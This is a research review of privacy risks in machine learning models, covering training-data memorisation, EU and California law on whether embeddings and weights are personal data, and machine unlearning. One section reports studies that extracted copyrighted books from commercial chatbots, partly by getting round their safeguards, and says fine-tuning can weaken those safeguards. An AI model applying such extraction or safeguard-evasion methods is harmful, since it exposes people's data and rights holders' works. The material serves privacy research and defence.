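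Larger models leaked more. In a comparison of models with the same design and training data, an attacker who supplied only the general layout of an email recovered 6 real Enron addresses per 5,000 attempts from the model with 160 million parameters and 263 from the one with 1.4 billion. The share of address-like strings that were real rose from 0.3% in the smallest model to 4.1% in the 1.4-billion-parameter model. Wei and colleagues also found that their larger models memorised details after fewer repetitions.

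In the Hubble experiments, the same number of copies of a text left a weaker trace in a model trained on 500 billion tokens than in one trained on 100 billion. On the tests used, biographies inserted only in the first quarter of training had faded by the end, while those inserted in the last quarter were easier to extract than those spread over the whole of training. Membership tests by Banaei and colleagues showed little such difference by the end of training, so the order of the data may protect people better against some kinds of test than others.

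Fine-tuning on a small private collection combines several of these risks. A hospital that adapts a model to its own letters trains on them last, often repeatedly, and with little other text to dilute them. *Towards the Anonymization of the Language Modeling* (Boutet, Magnana and Sénéchal, 2025) studied this with medical and legal texts and models that fill in missing words. The identifiers that occurred most often leaked most. Removing names was not enough, because other words can point to one person. If only one patient's letters mention a vertebra, a model that suggests the word may reveal that it was trained on that patient's letters. Boutet and colleagues therefore train the model to fill in only words that at least two patients' records share. The names in the medical records were realistic substitutes, so the experiment could not expose a real patient's name.

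Rarity can seem to contradict the effect of repetition, but the two often go together. A rare diagnosis may occur in only one patient's file and still appear there thirty times. The model then has many chances to learn the diagnosis and no other patients to connect it with. A rare detail that occurs only once is usually hard to extract, although the three unusual pictures from Imagen show that it can happen. (Models may need to memorise some rare examples to be accurate, as Feldman argued.)

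### What copied books show about personal data

Cooper reports that he and his colleagues recently recovered the entire first Harry Potter novel, nearly word for word, from Llama 3.1 70B, a model with openly available weights. This shows that a model's weights can hold several hundred pages of one text, but not that they hold a typical person's address. A famous novel is likely to occur in web data many times, as full copies and as quotations, while a private address may appear on only two pages.

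The Hubble experiments support the view that memorisation depends more on how often a text is repeated than on how famous its subject is. When Wei and colleagues inserted passages from popular and unpopular books into the training data equally often, the smaller models memorised both about equally well, and the larger ones showed only a slight difference. A private person whose details appear in many copied directories could therefore be at more risk than a celebrity whose details appear once.

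Estimates of how much text models memorise have the same limitation. In *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models*, Nolte, Finck and Meding (2025) argue that a model counts as personal data if personal data can be extracted from it, and they cite estimates that models memorise 0.1% to 10% of their training data. These figures measure the share of text memorised, in which repeated text is overrepresented, so they cannot be read as the share of people whose details a model would reveal.

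A dispute about books also shows how easily a test can overstate leakage. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, a study of fine-tuned commercial models, reported that they could reproduce up to 85–90% of some books. Cooper, who has worked on several extraction studies, argues that the method is invalid. The researchers gave the model a detailed summary of each excerpt, generated 100 versions of it, and counted any match of five or more words anywhere in the book. For a book of 300 excerpts, this produces 30,000 texts, about 100 times the length of the book. Common phrases would match by chance, and the summaries could reveal some of the wording. The study removed phrases that also appeared in the prompt, but Cooper says it lacked the control experiments needed to measure the remaining chance matches. He accepts that some of the longer matches, which run to hundreds of words, are genuine extraction.

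A test for personal data could go wrong in the same way. If a researcher gives a model a summary of someone's CV, asks for 100 versions of the full document, and counts every matching job title, the model will appear to know a lot about that person. Running the same test on people who were certainly not in the training data would show how many of the matches came from guessing.

### Services that hide what the weights hold

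Commercial chatbots have safeguards that research models lack. Their developers train them to refuse some requests, and separate filters may block an answer before it reaches the user. A refusal is therefore weak evidence about whether the model's weights store a training record.

In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four commercial models in August and September 2025. They gave each model the opening words of a book and repeatedly asked it to continue. They counted only long passages that were nearly identical to the original. The table shows each model's best result on the first Harry Potter novel.

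| Model | Had to get round safeguards | Share of the book recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Yes, 258 attempts | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 | No | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | Yes, 5,179 attempts | 4.0% |

The figures don't rank the models by how much they had memorised, because the researchers used different settings for each model. GPT-4.1 also refused to continue after the first chapter, so its 4.0% may reflect the refusal more than what its weights contain. Most of the experiments, which covered eleven books under copyright, recovered 10% or less. Ahmed and colleagues told the companies about the attack and waited 90 days before publishing. The attack still worked on some of the systems at the end of that period.

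Fine-tuning can also weaken these safeguards. Cooper describes an experiment in which Rando and Tramèr fine-tuned ChatGPT through OpenAI's public service and then extracted pieces of New York Times articles from the model's earlier training data. A company that keeps its weights secret may therefore still expose memorised text if it lets customers fine-tune the model. Anyone who downloads open weights can fine-tune them directly and run them without the provider's filters.

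Leakage can also look worse than it is when a model is used through a service. A chatbot that gives someone's correct address may have found it through a web search, or the user may have mentioned it in an earlier conversation. KC and colleagues distinguish a chatbot's memory feature, where a user can look up and delete stored information, from memorisation in the weights, where there is no entry to look up or delete. To test what the weights hold, a tester has to turn off both search and memory. Even then, an outsider usually can't check the training data, and finding the address on an old web page shows only that the developer could have collected it.

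Ahmed and colleagues did not test commercial models for personal data, and the ChatGPT figure of 16.9% comes from a 2023 service under an attack designed to make it behave abnormally. Neither result shows how often current services reveal names, addresses or health details from their training data. A provider could measure this by testing its own model with and without filters, and comparing the results for people in the training data with those for similar people outside it.

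## Whether data protection law treats embeddings and weights as personal data

Data protection law applies to a file of weights or a database of embeddings only if it contains personal data. If it does, any organisation in the EU that copies, shares or uses it needs a legal ground for doing so, and the people concerned have rights over it. Most stored face embeddings are clearly personal data for the organisation that uses them, but regulators and legal scholars disagree about whether weights are.

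The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, defines personal data as information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. Whether someone is identifiable depends on all the "means reasonably likely to be used" to identify them, by the holder of the data or by anyone else. Most of the disagreement is about what those means are and who has them.

### Anonymous for one holder, personal for another

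The leading case, EDPS v SRB, arose from the failure of the Spanish bank Banco Popular. The Single Resolution Board, the EU agency that winds up failing banks, collected comments from the bank's former shareholders and creditors. It passed some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte in pseudonymised form, so Deloitte did not see who had written them. Several people complained to the European Data Protection Supervisor that the agency had not told them it would share comments with Deloitte.

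The Court of Justice of the EU (2025), in *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P*, held that pseudonymised data is not always personal data for everyone. If pseudonymisation effectively prevents a recipient from identifying anyone, the data can be anonymous for that recipient while remaining personal for the sender. The EU agency in the case, which had sent pseudonymised comments to Deloitte, still had to tell the commenters about this recipient, because the duty arose when it collected the comments and knew who had written them. The case concerned a separate regulation for EU institutions, but Data Protection Report (2025), in *Pseudonymised data could fall outside data protection law*, notes that the Court called the two definitions of personal data essentially identical, so the ruling applies to the GDPR too.

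The European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2026), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, explains the test in more detail in *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation*, a consultation draft. Under the draft, identifying people means distinguishing them from others in a way that makes it possible to treat them differently. This doesn't require a name. If only one person on a street is wearing a black suit and walking a dog, that description identifies them.

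For data to be anonymous, the chance of identifying someone from it must be insignificant in practice, though not necessarily zero. Under the Court's case law, a holder can disregard means of identification that are impossible, that would take disproportionate time, cost and labour, or that the law prohibits. The EDPB adds that a legal prohibition counts only if it actually restrains the people concerned, and that a holder may need to consider cybercriminals. A contract clause does not count as a legal prohibition, although it can support technical measures.

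Data may still be personal for an organisation that can't itself identify anyone from it. If the organisation processes the data on behalf of a client, what matters is whether the client can identify the people. If it is reasonably likely to pass the data to someone who can identify them, the data is indirectly personal for the organisation as well.

### Stored embeddings and biometric data

A bank's face templates are personal data for the bank even if it stores no names with them, because it uses them to tell customers apart and decide who may log in. This holds even though a template is a list of 512 numbers. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) states that information can relate to a person even when only a machine can read it.

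Article 4(14) of the GDPR defines biometric data as personal data that results from specific technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics and allows or confirms their unique identification. Article 9 prohibits processing such data to uniquely identify someone, unless an exception such as explicit consent applies. Under Recital 51, part of the regulation's explanatory introduction, a photograph is biometric data only when someone processes it by a specific technical means that allows unique identification or authentication.

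A template that a bank uses for logins meets this description. So does a protected template, as long as the bank can still use it to recognise the customer. An embedding from a general image encoder that a company stores to find duplicate pictures is a harder case. It may be personal data if the picture shows someone, but the company isn't trying to identify that person. Such embeddings also identify people much less reliably than face templates do, so Article 9's biometric rule probably does not cover this use. If the company started searching the same embeddings for a particular person, the rule could apply.

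Text embeddings can also be sensitive because Article 9 protects health data. A hospital that embeds a doctor's note is processing health data about the patient. The note may also be the doctor's personal data, since the Court of Justice of the EU held in the SRB case that opinions are necessarily closely linked to the people who express them. The hospital can't avoid the stricter rules by mixing these notes with harmless text. The EDPB cites an earlier judgment under which Article 9's prohibition covers a dataset collected as a whole if it contains even one sensitive item that the collector could not separate out when collecting it.

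### The dispute over weights

Veale, Binns and Edwards argued in *Algorithms that remember* (2018) that models open to inversion or membership attacks may be personal data. Nolte and colleagues cite them for a comparison between models and pseudonymised data. The weights alone reveal nothing about anyone to a person who reads them, but the right additional information might make it possible to recover facts about people in the training data. If weights are like pseudonymised data, then after EDPS v SRB they may be personal data for an organisation that can attack them and anonymous for one that can't, which is a narrower conclusion than the comparison once seemed to support.

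Hamburg's data protection authority took the opposite view in a 2024 discussion paper on large language models. As Nolte and colleagues summarise it, the paper argues that training turns personal data into abstract mathematical representations and probability weights, and that the model learns correlations between tokens and stores no personal data. The Danish authority had earlier compared models to statistical reports, which contain only aggregated results. On this view, the GDPR still applies to training and to whatever a chatbot outputs about someone, but holding the weights is not processing personal data.

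Nolte and colleagues reject this view for four reasons:

- The form in which a file encodes information is irrelevant. Nobody can read a JPEG's bytes either, but a photograph of someone is still personal data.
- Nobody can enter a person's name into a statistical report and get personal data back, as they can with a language model.
- Information doesn't have to be accurate to be personal data, so the fact that models are often wrong does not settle the matter.
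- Editing a model's weights can change what it outputs about a particular person, which suggests that the weights store the information.

In one experiment, researchers edited an open model, GPT-J 6B, so that it completed a sentence about the US president's surname with "Macron" instead of "Trump". When they rephrased the question, the model still answered "Trump". This is good evidence that weights can hold a fact about a person and that editing may not fully remove it. The researchers chose a public figure to avoid exposing anyone else, but a president's name appears very often in web text, so the experiment provides no evidence about private people.

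The argument about format is the strongest. A compressed or encrypted file is also an abstract representation of its contents, yet it can still contain personal data, so Hamburg's description of how models encode information can't decide the legal question. But the argument doesn't show that a particular model holds anything about a particular person. Nolte and colleagues accept that this depends on how much effort it takes to retrieve personal data from that model, and they expect few language models to qualify as anonymous.

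KC and colleagues argue that memorising personal data is itself processing that needs a legal ground, even if nobody extracts the data. They also argue that the harm grows as the information becomes easier to obtain. On their view, a developer would have to justify memorisation at the training stage, rather than wait to see whether an attack succeeds.

### Opinion 28/2024

In September 2024 the Irish data protection authority asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) whether a model trained on personal data is always anonymous. The EDPB answered in December that such a model is not always anonymous. A model can never be anonymous if its purpose is to provide personal data about people in its training data, as when a developer fine-tunes a speech generator on one person's recordings to imitate their voice.

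For other models, the national authority has to decide case by case whether the model is anonymous. A model is anonymous only if two risks are insignificant for every person in the training data: that someone extracts personal data directly from the model, and that someone obtains it through queries, deliberately or by accident. The EDPB expects most models to need a thorough evaluation before anyone can conclude that they are anonymous.

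The result may differ between a model that only a company's employees can use and one that anyone can download. Filters on a chatbot's answers may reduce the risk from queries but not the risk from direct access to the weights, and the authority should consider both. If a developer can't document effective measures, the authority may find that the developer has breached its duty to demonstrate compliance, even without extracting anything from the model.

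Developers have a strong incentive to claim that their models are anonymous. According to the EDPB, if a company unlawfully trains a model on personal data but then makes the model anonymous, and can show that running it involves no personal data, the GDPR does not apply to that later use. The unlawful training should not affect that use either.

### The draft criteria for anonymity

The draft guidelines, adopted on 7 July 2026, update guidance from 2014 and cover all kinds of data. The EDPB proposes three criteria:

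- No record isolation: the data contains no unique combination of attributes that relates to a single person.
- No linkage: nobody can connect a record with other information about the same person.
- No inference: nobody can draw a "specific and meaningful" conclusion about a person from the data.

Data that meets all three criteria is anonymous. If it fails one, it may still be anonymous, but the holder has to investigate further. For example, a record may be unique even though no one could realistically use it to single someone out.

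Weights usually contain no separate records to isolate or link, so the inference criterion matters most for them. An inference is specific if it concerns one identifiable person. It is meaningful only if it is liable to affect that person's rights and interests and relies on the data under assessment. A conclusion that somebody could also draw from general knowledge or facts about the general population doesn't count. The EDPB gives the example of a bank that learns from old loan records which kinds of borrowers tend to default, and rates a new applicant as risky. The rating is personal data about the applicant, but it does not make the old loan records personal.

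The best way to tell whether a conclusion relies on someone's data is to trace how it was reached, but this is rarely possible with a large neural network. Paragraph 71b therefore allows a comparison of what can be inferred about John Smith from A(D) and from A(D′), where D is the original dataset, D′ is the same dataset without any of his data, and A is the process applied to each, which for a model is training. If the inference works equally well from both, it comes from what the other records show about people like him, but if it works only from A(D), it relies on his data.

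Wei and colleagues made a similar comparison by training matching models with and without planted biographies, but they added many people's at once.

The test in paragraph 71b is more lenient than a literal reading of the earlier opinion, in which the EDPB said that outputs must not relate to the people in the training data. A correct guess about such a person does relate to them, but under the draft guidelines it would not count as evidence that the weights are personal data if a model trained without that person's data made the same guess. ChatGPT's false statement that a Norwegian man was a murderer was personal data because it was about him. Whether it is also evidence that the weights are personal data depends on whether a model trained without his data would have produced something similar.

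Brännvall and colleagues point out that differential privacy limits this difference and that a membership test tries to detect it. The unit of privacy has to be all of a person's data, because D′ leaves all of it out. If a tester thinks there is a 1% chance that Alex was in the training data, seeing a model trained with a guarantee of ε = 1 and δ = 0 can raise that chance to at most 2.7%. At ε = 8, the limit is 96.8%. The guidelines do not mention differential privacy, and Brännvall and colleagues know of no data protection authority that has set acceptable values for its parameters.

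The comparison is difficult to carry out directly for a large language model. Someone would have to find everything about John Smith in the training data, including articles by other people, and retrain the model without it. Training is also random, so two models can differ for reasons unrelated to him. If the developer has already deleted the training data, the comparison is impossible. The EDPB then lets the developer argue that the inference could have come from general knowledge or population-level information.

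### Anonymity for every individual

The EDPB requires the risk of identification to be insignificant for every person in the data. An attack can succeed even if it works against only one person. If a dataset contains both anonymous and personal records and the holder does not treat them separately, the whole dataset counts as containing personal data.

Under this rule, the share of members found at a low false positive rate matters more than averages such as the AUC or the overall linkability score, because these averages can look safe even when a few people are badly exposed.

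The attacker must also have reason to believe the result. In the EDPB's example, someone infers every employee's salary from a dataset but gets only one right with significant confidence, and cannot tell which, so the inference criterion is not violated. A membership test that is slightly better than chance on average, but gives no confident answer about anyone, may likewise be too weak to matter. The guidelines set no minimum level of confidence, so it is unclear whether being right 70% of the time, for example, would be enough.

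Membership must also reveal something that could affect the person. In the EDPB's example, Alex's presence in a dataset reveals that Alex belongs to a rowing club. If a model was trained on a clinic's records, presence in its training data could reveal that someone was a patient there. Presence in a huge collection of web photographs usually reveals much less, though it might still matter to someone who wants to object to the collection.

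### How the criteria compare with template requirements

Brännvall and colleagues note that the draft guidelines do not refer to any existing standards on privacy risk and de-identification. The table's comparison with ISO/IEC 24745 is therefore an interpretation that neither the EDPB nor the standards bodies have endorsed.

| Template requirement | Nearest legal criterion | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
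| Irreversibility | No inference | The legal criterion covers any meaningful conclusion that relies on the person's data, not just recovery of the sample |
| Unlinkability | No linkage | The legal criterion covers links to any other information about the person, not just other templates |
| Renewability | None | Replacing a template does not make the stolen copy anonymous |
| None | No record isolation | A template has to be distinctive to be useful |

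The strict ISO/IEC wording of irreversibility comes close to ruling out inference. Many engineers use a weaker version, which a template could meet while still allowing someone to infer its owner's ethnicity.

Replacing a stolen template limits the damage, but the thief may still be able to learn something from the old one. The GDPR imposes duties in such situations, including reporting many breaches to the supervisory authority, but it does not make replaceability a criterion for anonymity.

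A bank needs each biometric template to match one customer and almost nobody else, so the records in a good template database will normally be unique and therefore easy to isolate. A template protection scheme could meet every ISO/IEC requirement and still leave the bank with personal data. The scheme reduces the harm from a breach, but the GDPR still applies to the database.

Engineers who test under full disclosure assume the attacker has the templates and all the keys, whereas a holder applying the GDPR considers what particular people are reasonably likely to have. An encrypted template fails the full-disclosure test because anyone with the key can decrypt it, but it may be anonymous for a recipient who has no realistic way to get the key. The EDPB also offers a simplified approach that ignores differences between recipients. This approach is closer to full disclosure and may lead a holder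 to treat some anonymous data as personal.

### A leaked face database

If a thief steals a bank's unprotected face embeddings without the customers' names, and the bank used a freely available face model, the thief can run social media photographs through the same model and look for matches, or rebuild faces from the embeddings. Both are means reasonably likely to be used, and their illegality is unlikely to deter someone who has already stolen the data. The embeddings are therefore personal data for the thief and for anyone who receives them and has similar means.

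A single match may not be conclusive. At a false match rate of 1 in 10,000, a man who isn't among 1,000 enrolled people has about a 10% chance of matching at least one template. If the thief knows that the man is a customer, and the system recognises 95% of genuine pairs, about nine in ten matches will be with the right template. That accuracy is probably enough for the thief to distinguish him and treat him differently.

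Whether stolen protected templates are personal data for the thief depends on whether the thief can also get the keys. If the bank keeps the keys on a separate, secure system, the templates may be anonymous for the thief while remaining personal for the bank. Poor security can change this, as the EDPB shows with the example of a media company that shares data which can be connected to individuals only through information on its own servers. The company's security is out of date and hackers have broken into its systems before, so they could plausibly get both parts, and the shared data is not anonymous for them. The risk is greater for a bank that stores keys beside templates, because the thief gets both at once. If the keys leak later, data that was anonymous for the thief can become personal.

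### A hospital's text vectors

A hospital that stores text vectors usually keeps a reference from each vector to the original note, so the vectors are clearly personal data for the hospital. They are also personal data for a cloud company that hosts them on the hospital's behalf, even if its staff can't recover any of the notes, because the test is whether the hospital can identify the patients.

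An independent research institute that receives only the vectors, by contrast, would have to consider whether it could use the same embedding model, recover enough text to single out a patient, and link that text to a real person. The inversion experiments on health-related prompts don't settle this, because the prompts were not clinical notes and the researchers did not measure how often they recovered names correctly.

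Anonymity is hard to establish here because the rule applies to every individual. If an attacker could recover one note that names a patient or describes a disease only one local person has, the whole store would count as containing personal data unless the institute separated the vulnerable vectors from the rest. Removing names before embedding would help with notes that name patients, but not with notes that identify someone by a rare disease.

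### An open-weight language model

A developer that publishes weights has to consider what anyone who downloads them could do with them. The EDPB cites a case about a press release that an EU institution issued to journalists. The Court considered the research skills of investigative journalists, not just those of an average reader, because investigative journalists would be among the readers. Similarly, the people who download a popular model include some who are skilled at extracting training data, and they can run the model without a commercial service's filters.

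Inferring a well-known fact about a famous person is arguably not "meaningful" under the draft criteria. A model's ability to give the US president's surname depends on training data about that person, but anyone could get the name from general knowledge. If that reading is right, the GPT-J experiment would not by itself show that the model fails the inference criterion.

Researchers have obtained real phone numbers from older open models, especially numbers that occurred dozens of times in the training data, though some were probably guesses. If even one private person's number came from the training data, and an attacker could recognise it as genuine and connect it with its owner, the likelihood of extracting personal data would not be insignificant for that person. Nolte and colleagues stress that a phone number published on a website is still personal data under the GDPR.

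Developers who train on unfiltered web text will therefore find it hard to show that their open weights are anonymous. Passing known extraction tests is evidence only that a model resists those tests. Anonymity would be easier to show for a small model trained on carefully filtered text, or for one with a strong differential privacy guarantee for each person.

The legal status of a model behind a query service is less clear. Brännvall and colleagues point out that the draft guidelines don't specify whether to assess the model's weights or its answers. A service that limits queries and returns only short labels might pass if only its answers were assessed, while the weights its provider holds would fail. The provider would then still be processing personal data, even if its customers were not. In November 2026, Brännvall and colleagues were still relying on the consultation version of the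 guidelines, which they warn may change.

### Proposed changes to the EU definition

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the definition of personal data as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital laws. The new text would have said that information is not necessarily personal data for one organisation just because another can identify the person. The Commission presented the change as taking account of EDPS v SRB, according to *EU member states leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition* (IAPP, 2026). The European Data Protection Supervisor, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, objected that it would significantly narrow the concept of personal data.

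The member states removed the amendment from a draft in February 2026. The Council of the EU (2026), which represents their governments, announced its negotiating position in *Digital rulebook* on 21 October. White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, reports that the position keeps the existing definition and adds rules on pseudonymisation. It would also allow some use of sensitive data for biometric verification and for training AI models, with safeguards. Agence Europe, in *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR*, describes an earlier draft that would have permitted biometric identity checks only where necessary and proportionate.

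The European Parliament had not agreed on its position when White wrote on 22 October, so final negotiations could not begin. Svenskt Näringsliv, a Swedish business federation, reports in *Digital Omnibus* that Parliament had paused its talks because of divisions within the EPP, its largest party group. Until the two institutions agree on a text, the existing definition and the Court's interpretation of it continue to apply.

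### California's rule on AI systems

Assembly Bill 1008, passed in 2024 and in force since January 2025, amended the California Consumer Privacy Act to state that personal information can exist in abstract digital formats. Its examples include compressed and encrypted files, metadata, and AI systems that can output personal information. A company in California therefore can't rely on Hamburg's argument that training has turned the data into mathematical representations. A database of embeddings could also count as personal information in an abstract digital format if the company can reasonably link them to particular people.

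The amendment does not specify how to test whether a system is capable of outputting personal information, or whether a correct guess counts. It has no counterpart to the EDPB's comparison of models trained with and without someone's data. The Act also excludes much information that is lawfully available to the public, and it applies mainly to businesses above certain thresholds for size or data trading. A model that reproduces a telephone number from its owner's public website could therefore raise a problem under the GDPR but not under the California Act.

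## Whether a person can be removed from a trained model as a template is revoked

If a model's weights are personal data, people in the training data may have a right to erasure. Nolte and colleagues argue that the GDPR's rights of access, correction and erasure extend to information inside a model. A developer can't delete one person's contribution the way a bank deletes a template. The developer must rely on unlearning, which means removing the influence of chosen data from a trained model.

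Properly revoking a template has four parts: the system stops accepting the old template, the bank issues a new one, nobody can link the two, and the old one is of little use to a thief. ISO/IEC wrote these requirements for records of individual people, so applying them to unlearning is an interpretation that goes beyond the standard.

### Retraining without one person

The surest way to remove a woman's photographs from a face model is to delete them from the training set and train again from the start. Researchers call this exact unlearning. Training involves chance, so two runs on the same data give different weights, and the definition has to compare probabilities. According to *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025), exact unlearning requires

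distribution of U(A(D), D, F) = distribution of A(D without F)

where A is the training procedure, D the full dataset, F the data to remove and U the unlearning procedure.

Retraining a model without one person's data takes about as much computation as the original training, and it requires the rest of the training data. A developer who deleted all the photographs after training, to protect the people in them, can no longer remove someone this way.

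Sharding reduces the amount of retraining. The developer splits the data into, say, 20 parts, trains a separate model on each, and combines their outputs. When the woman asks for deletion, the developer retrains only the model that used her photographs, which takes a twentieth of the computation needed to retrain all 20. But if 20 people ask at once and their data lies in random parts, the developer has to retrain about 13 of the 20 models on average. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) note in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that even with sharding the cost may be too high for some developers.

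Each of the 20 models is also trained on less data, which tends to lower accuracy. Face models might also leak more, since Öztürk and Marcel found that people in the training data were easier to detect when the training set was small. However, they did not test sharded models, and an outsider who sees only the combined output might learn less.

### Adjusting the weights instead

Approximate unlearning starts from the existing weights and changes them, which takes far less computing than retraining. Common methods include:

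- Fine-tuning on the remaining data, in the hope that traces of the removed data fade.
- Gradient ascent, which reverses the usual training step and raises the loss on the removed data.
- Training on the removed examples with random labels.
- Estimating from the curvature of the loss how the weights would have differed without the data, and shifting them by that amount.

Used on ordinary neural networks, these methods come with no guarantee. Certified unlearning, by contrast, requires a proof that for every set S of possible models

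P(U(A(D), D, F) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(R(D without F) ∈ S) + δ

and the same with the two sides swapped. R is a reference procedure that never uses the removed data. The formula has the same form as differential privacy, so a model trained with differential privacy for each person already satisfies it for one deletion without any change to the weights. For 100 deletions, the simple bound grows to 100 times ε, and the developer would eventually have to retrain.

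Certified methods for neural networks are recent and have their own drawbacks. One, called rewind-to-delete, goes back to an earlier saved copy of the model, continues training on the remaining data and adds noise. Its proof covers only training that uses the whole dataset at every step, which is impractical for large models.

In *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026) tested several unlearning methods. They set aside 4,500 pictures from the training set of an image classifier. In each run they trained the classifier on a random half of these pictures plus the rest of the training set, then applied unlearning to remove that half. If the removal worked perfectly, nobody could tell from the final model which half had been used. An auditor guessed which pictures were in it, and the number of correct guesses gave a lower bound on ε.

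The bound was 79.5 for gradient ascent and 81.5 for fine-tuning on the remaining data. A curvature-based method reached 142.5, although its designers had proved a guarantee for it. Their proof assumes a convex loss (one with a single valley), which neural networks don't have. On a model trained on Shakespeare's plays, gradient ascent scored only 0.17, so a good result on one dataset may not carry over to another.

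These bounds are far above the ε of 1 to 8 common in private training, but they apply to the removal of about 2,250 pictures together. Divided evenly, a bound of 79.5 is about 0.035 per picture. The audit is strong evidence that the removal as a whole left traces, but it doesn't show that any particular picture is badly exposed.

The certified methods passed the audit. For one of them, the audit's bound stayed near zero even when the proven guarantee allowed an ε of 100,000, which is no protection at all. Passing is therefore little evidence of removal here, because the audit may have been too weak to find the remaining traces.

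### Removed information that comes back

Information that an approximate method has removed from a model sometimes returns after routine changes to the model, whereas a revoked template stays revoked when the bank updates its software.

One such change is quantization, which compresses a model by storing each weight with fewer bits. If unlearning moves a weight from 0.32 to 0.34 and the compressed format can store only multiples of 0.1, both values become 0.3 and compression undoes the unlearning. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) calls this one of the easiest attacks because it needs no special prompts or further training. The paper's own method held up fairly well. After compression to 4 bits, its score for word-for-word recall of removed news articles rose from 1.1 to 5.8 out of 100, and the score for removed books did not rise.

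Further training can also restore removed information, even when the new data is unrelated to it. *DurableUn* (2026) fine-tuned unlearned language models for 50 steps on 200 unrelated examples. Accuracy on the removed material rose from 2.8% to 43.6% in models unlearned with gradient ascent, and from 1.1% to 22.2% in those unlearned with SalUn, which changes only the weights most relevant to the removed data. With the paper's own method, accuracy fell from 4.0% to zero. But at the same setting, the model's accuracy on the material it was supposed to keep was only 4.5%, so the method may have succeeded by making the model forget nearly everything.

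Tests that retrain on related material are harder to interpret, because any model can learn from such material. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) therefore gives the same further training to the unlearned model and to one that never trained on the removed data. Only a faster recovery by the unlearned model counts as evidence that something had remained. Compression tests also need a control, because a compressed model can get worse at everything, so a low score afterwards isn't proof of thorough removal. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026) examined 150 unlearned models with 20 measures, and scores on some measures fell after compression in many of the models.

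Compressing a model recovers less of the removed information when newer unlearning methods are used. *KUDA* (2026) found no consistent recovery at 4 or 8 bits, and *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) found less recovery with several compression methods. With *RepSelect* (2026), compression and harmless further training raised the probability of the removed answers by at most 0.1 points. Deliberate retraining on related documents was a stronger attack in the same experiments.

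*Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) found that none of the methods it tested withstood such retraining, which restored nearly all of the removed performance within 200 steps. A developer who keeps control of the weights can reapply the removal after each update with little computation, but someone who has downloaded the model has no reason to do so.

Most of these experiments removed news articles, novels or information about hazardous biology, not facts about private people. A single phone number might be easier or harder to remove than a novel, and these results don't show which.

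### Removing a face from a recognition model

Some face classifiers can identify only the people they were trained on. *Machine Unlearning in Low-Dimensional Feature Subspace* (2026) found that several simple methods could remove one person from a classifier that identified 200 people and match a retrained model. By contrast, the recognition models that banks and police use also work for people outside the training data.

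Exact unlearning does not stop a face recognition model from recognising the person removed, because the model can recognise people it never trained on. In *Damnatio Memoriae*, Öztürk, Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 100,000 people and tested it on 1,000 others. At a false match rate of 1 in 10,000, it matched 91.2% of pairs of photographs of the same person.

Making someone unrecognisable requires the opposite of forgetting: the developer has to train the model on that person's photographs until it fails on them. Zakharov (2025), in *Face Identity Unlearning for Retrieval via Embedding Dispersion*, found that standard unlearning methods could stop a model from naming people but left their embeddings in tight clusters, so a search still found them. His own method pushes the embeddings apart. For each photograph i, its stricter version lowers

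max(0, m + highest similarity between i and another photograph of the same person)

where m is a margin. Öztürk and colleagues proposed a method that gives every photograph its own fixed target direction, nearly at right angles to all the others, and trains the model to place the photograph there. The table shows the share of same-person pairs recognised at the same false match rate. The last column used averaged templates, so its figures are comparable only with each other.

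| Model | Photographs used for forgetting | Other photographs of the same people | People the model should still recognise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 91.2% | 91.2% | 98.8% |
| Reversed gradient (NegGrad+) | 99.8% | 82.9% | 97.8% |
| Pushing embeddings apart (Zakharov) | 9.7% | 12.8% | 98.0% |
| Fixed targets (Öztürk and colleagues) | 0.0% | 10.6% | 95.2% |

The general-purpose method, which reverses the usual training step, made the photographs used for forgetting easier to match. The two methods designed for faces worked much better, but neither made people unrecognisable in new photographs. At a looser false match rate of 1%, the model with fixed targets still matched 38% of pairs of new photographs. Using fixed targets also made it harder to find other people in a large database, although this effect almost disappeared with a different type of network.

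Old templates weaken the effect further. Öztürk and colleagues averaged several embeddings of each forgotten person, which an operator could do if its records already showed which pictures belonged together. With fixed targets, about 1% of new photographs matched a single picture, but 27% matched the average. For another method, the share rose from 12% to 95%. The operator therefore has to delete its old database records as well as change the model.

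Someone who wants to be removed from a surveillance system would first have to give its operator a set of labelled photographs. *CURE* (2025) does not need identity labels, but when Öztürk and colleagues tested it, the model became much worse at recognising everyone else. They gave every method the same amount of training, so CURE might do better with its own settings.

Even perfectly removing a person from a trained model would have a different effect from revoking a template. A customer whose template is revoked gets a new one and can log in again, but a model from which the customer had been removed would fail to recognise them at every bank that used it.

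### Comparing a model before and after

Suppose a company publishes the average salary of its 1,000 employees as 40,000. One of them asks the company to remove her data, and it publishes a new average of 39,980 for the remaining 999. Anyone who saw both figures can work out her salary:

1,000 × 40,000 − 999 × 39,980 = 59,980

Neither average alone reveals much about her, but the two together reveal her salary, so the company exposed her even though it carried out the deletion correctly. If it had rounded both averages to the nearest 10, a reader could work out only that she earned between about 50,000 and 70,000. If it had waited and removed ten people together, a reader could work out only the total of their ten salaries.

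Bertran, Tang and colleagues did the same with real models in *Reconstruction Attacks on Machine Unlearning* (2024). A linear regression predicts a number, such as income, from a weighted sum of a person's attributes x. If β₁ are the weights before a deletion and β₂ the weights after full retraining, then

C(β₁ − β₂) = a · x

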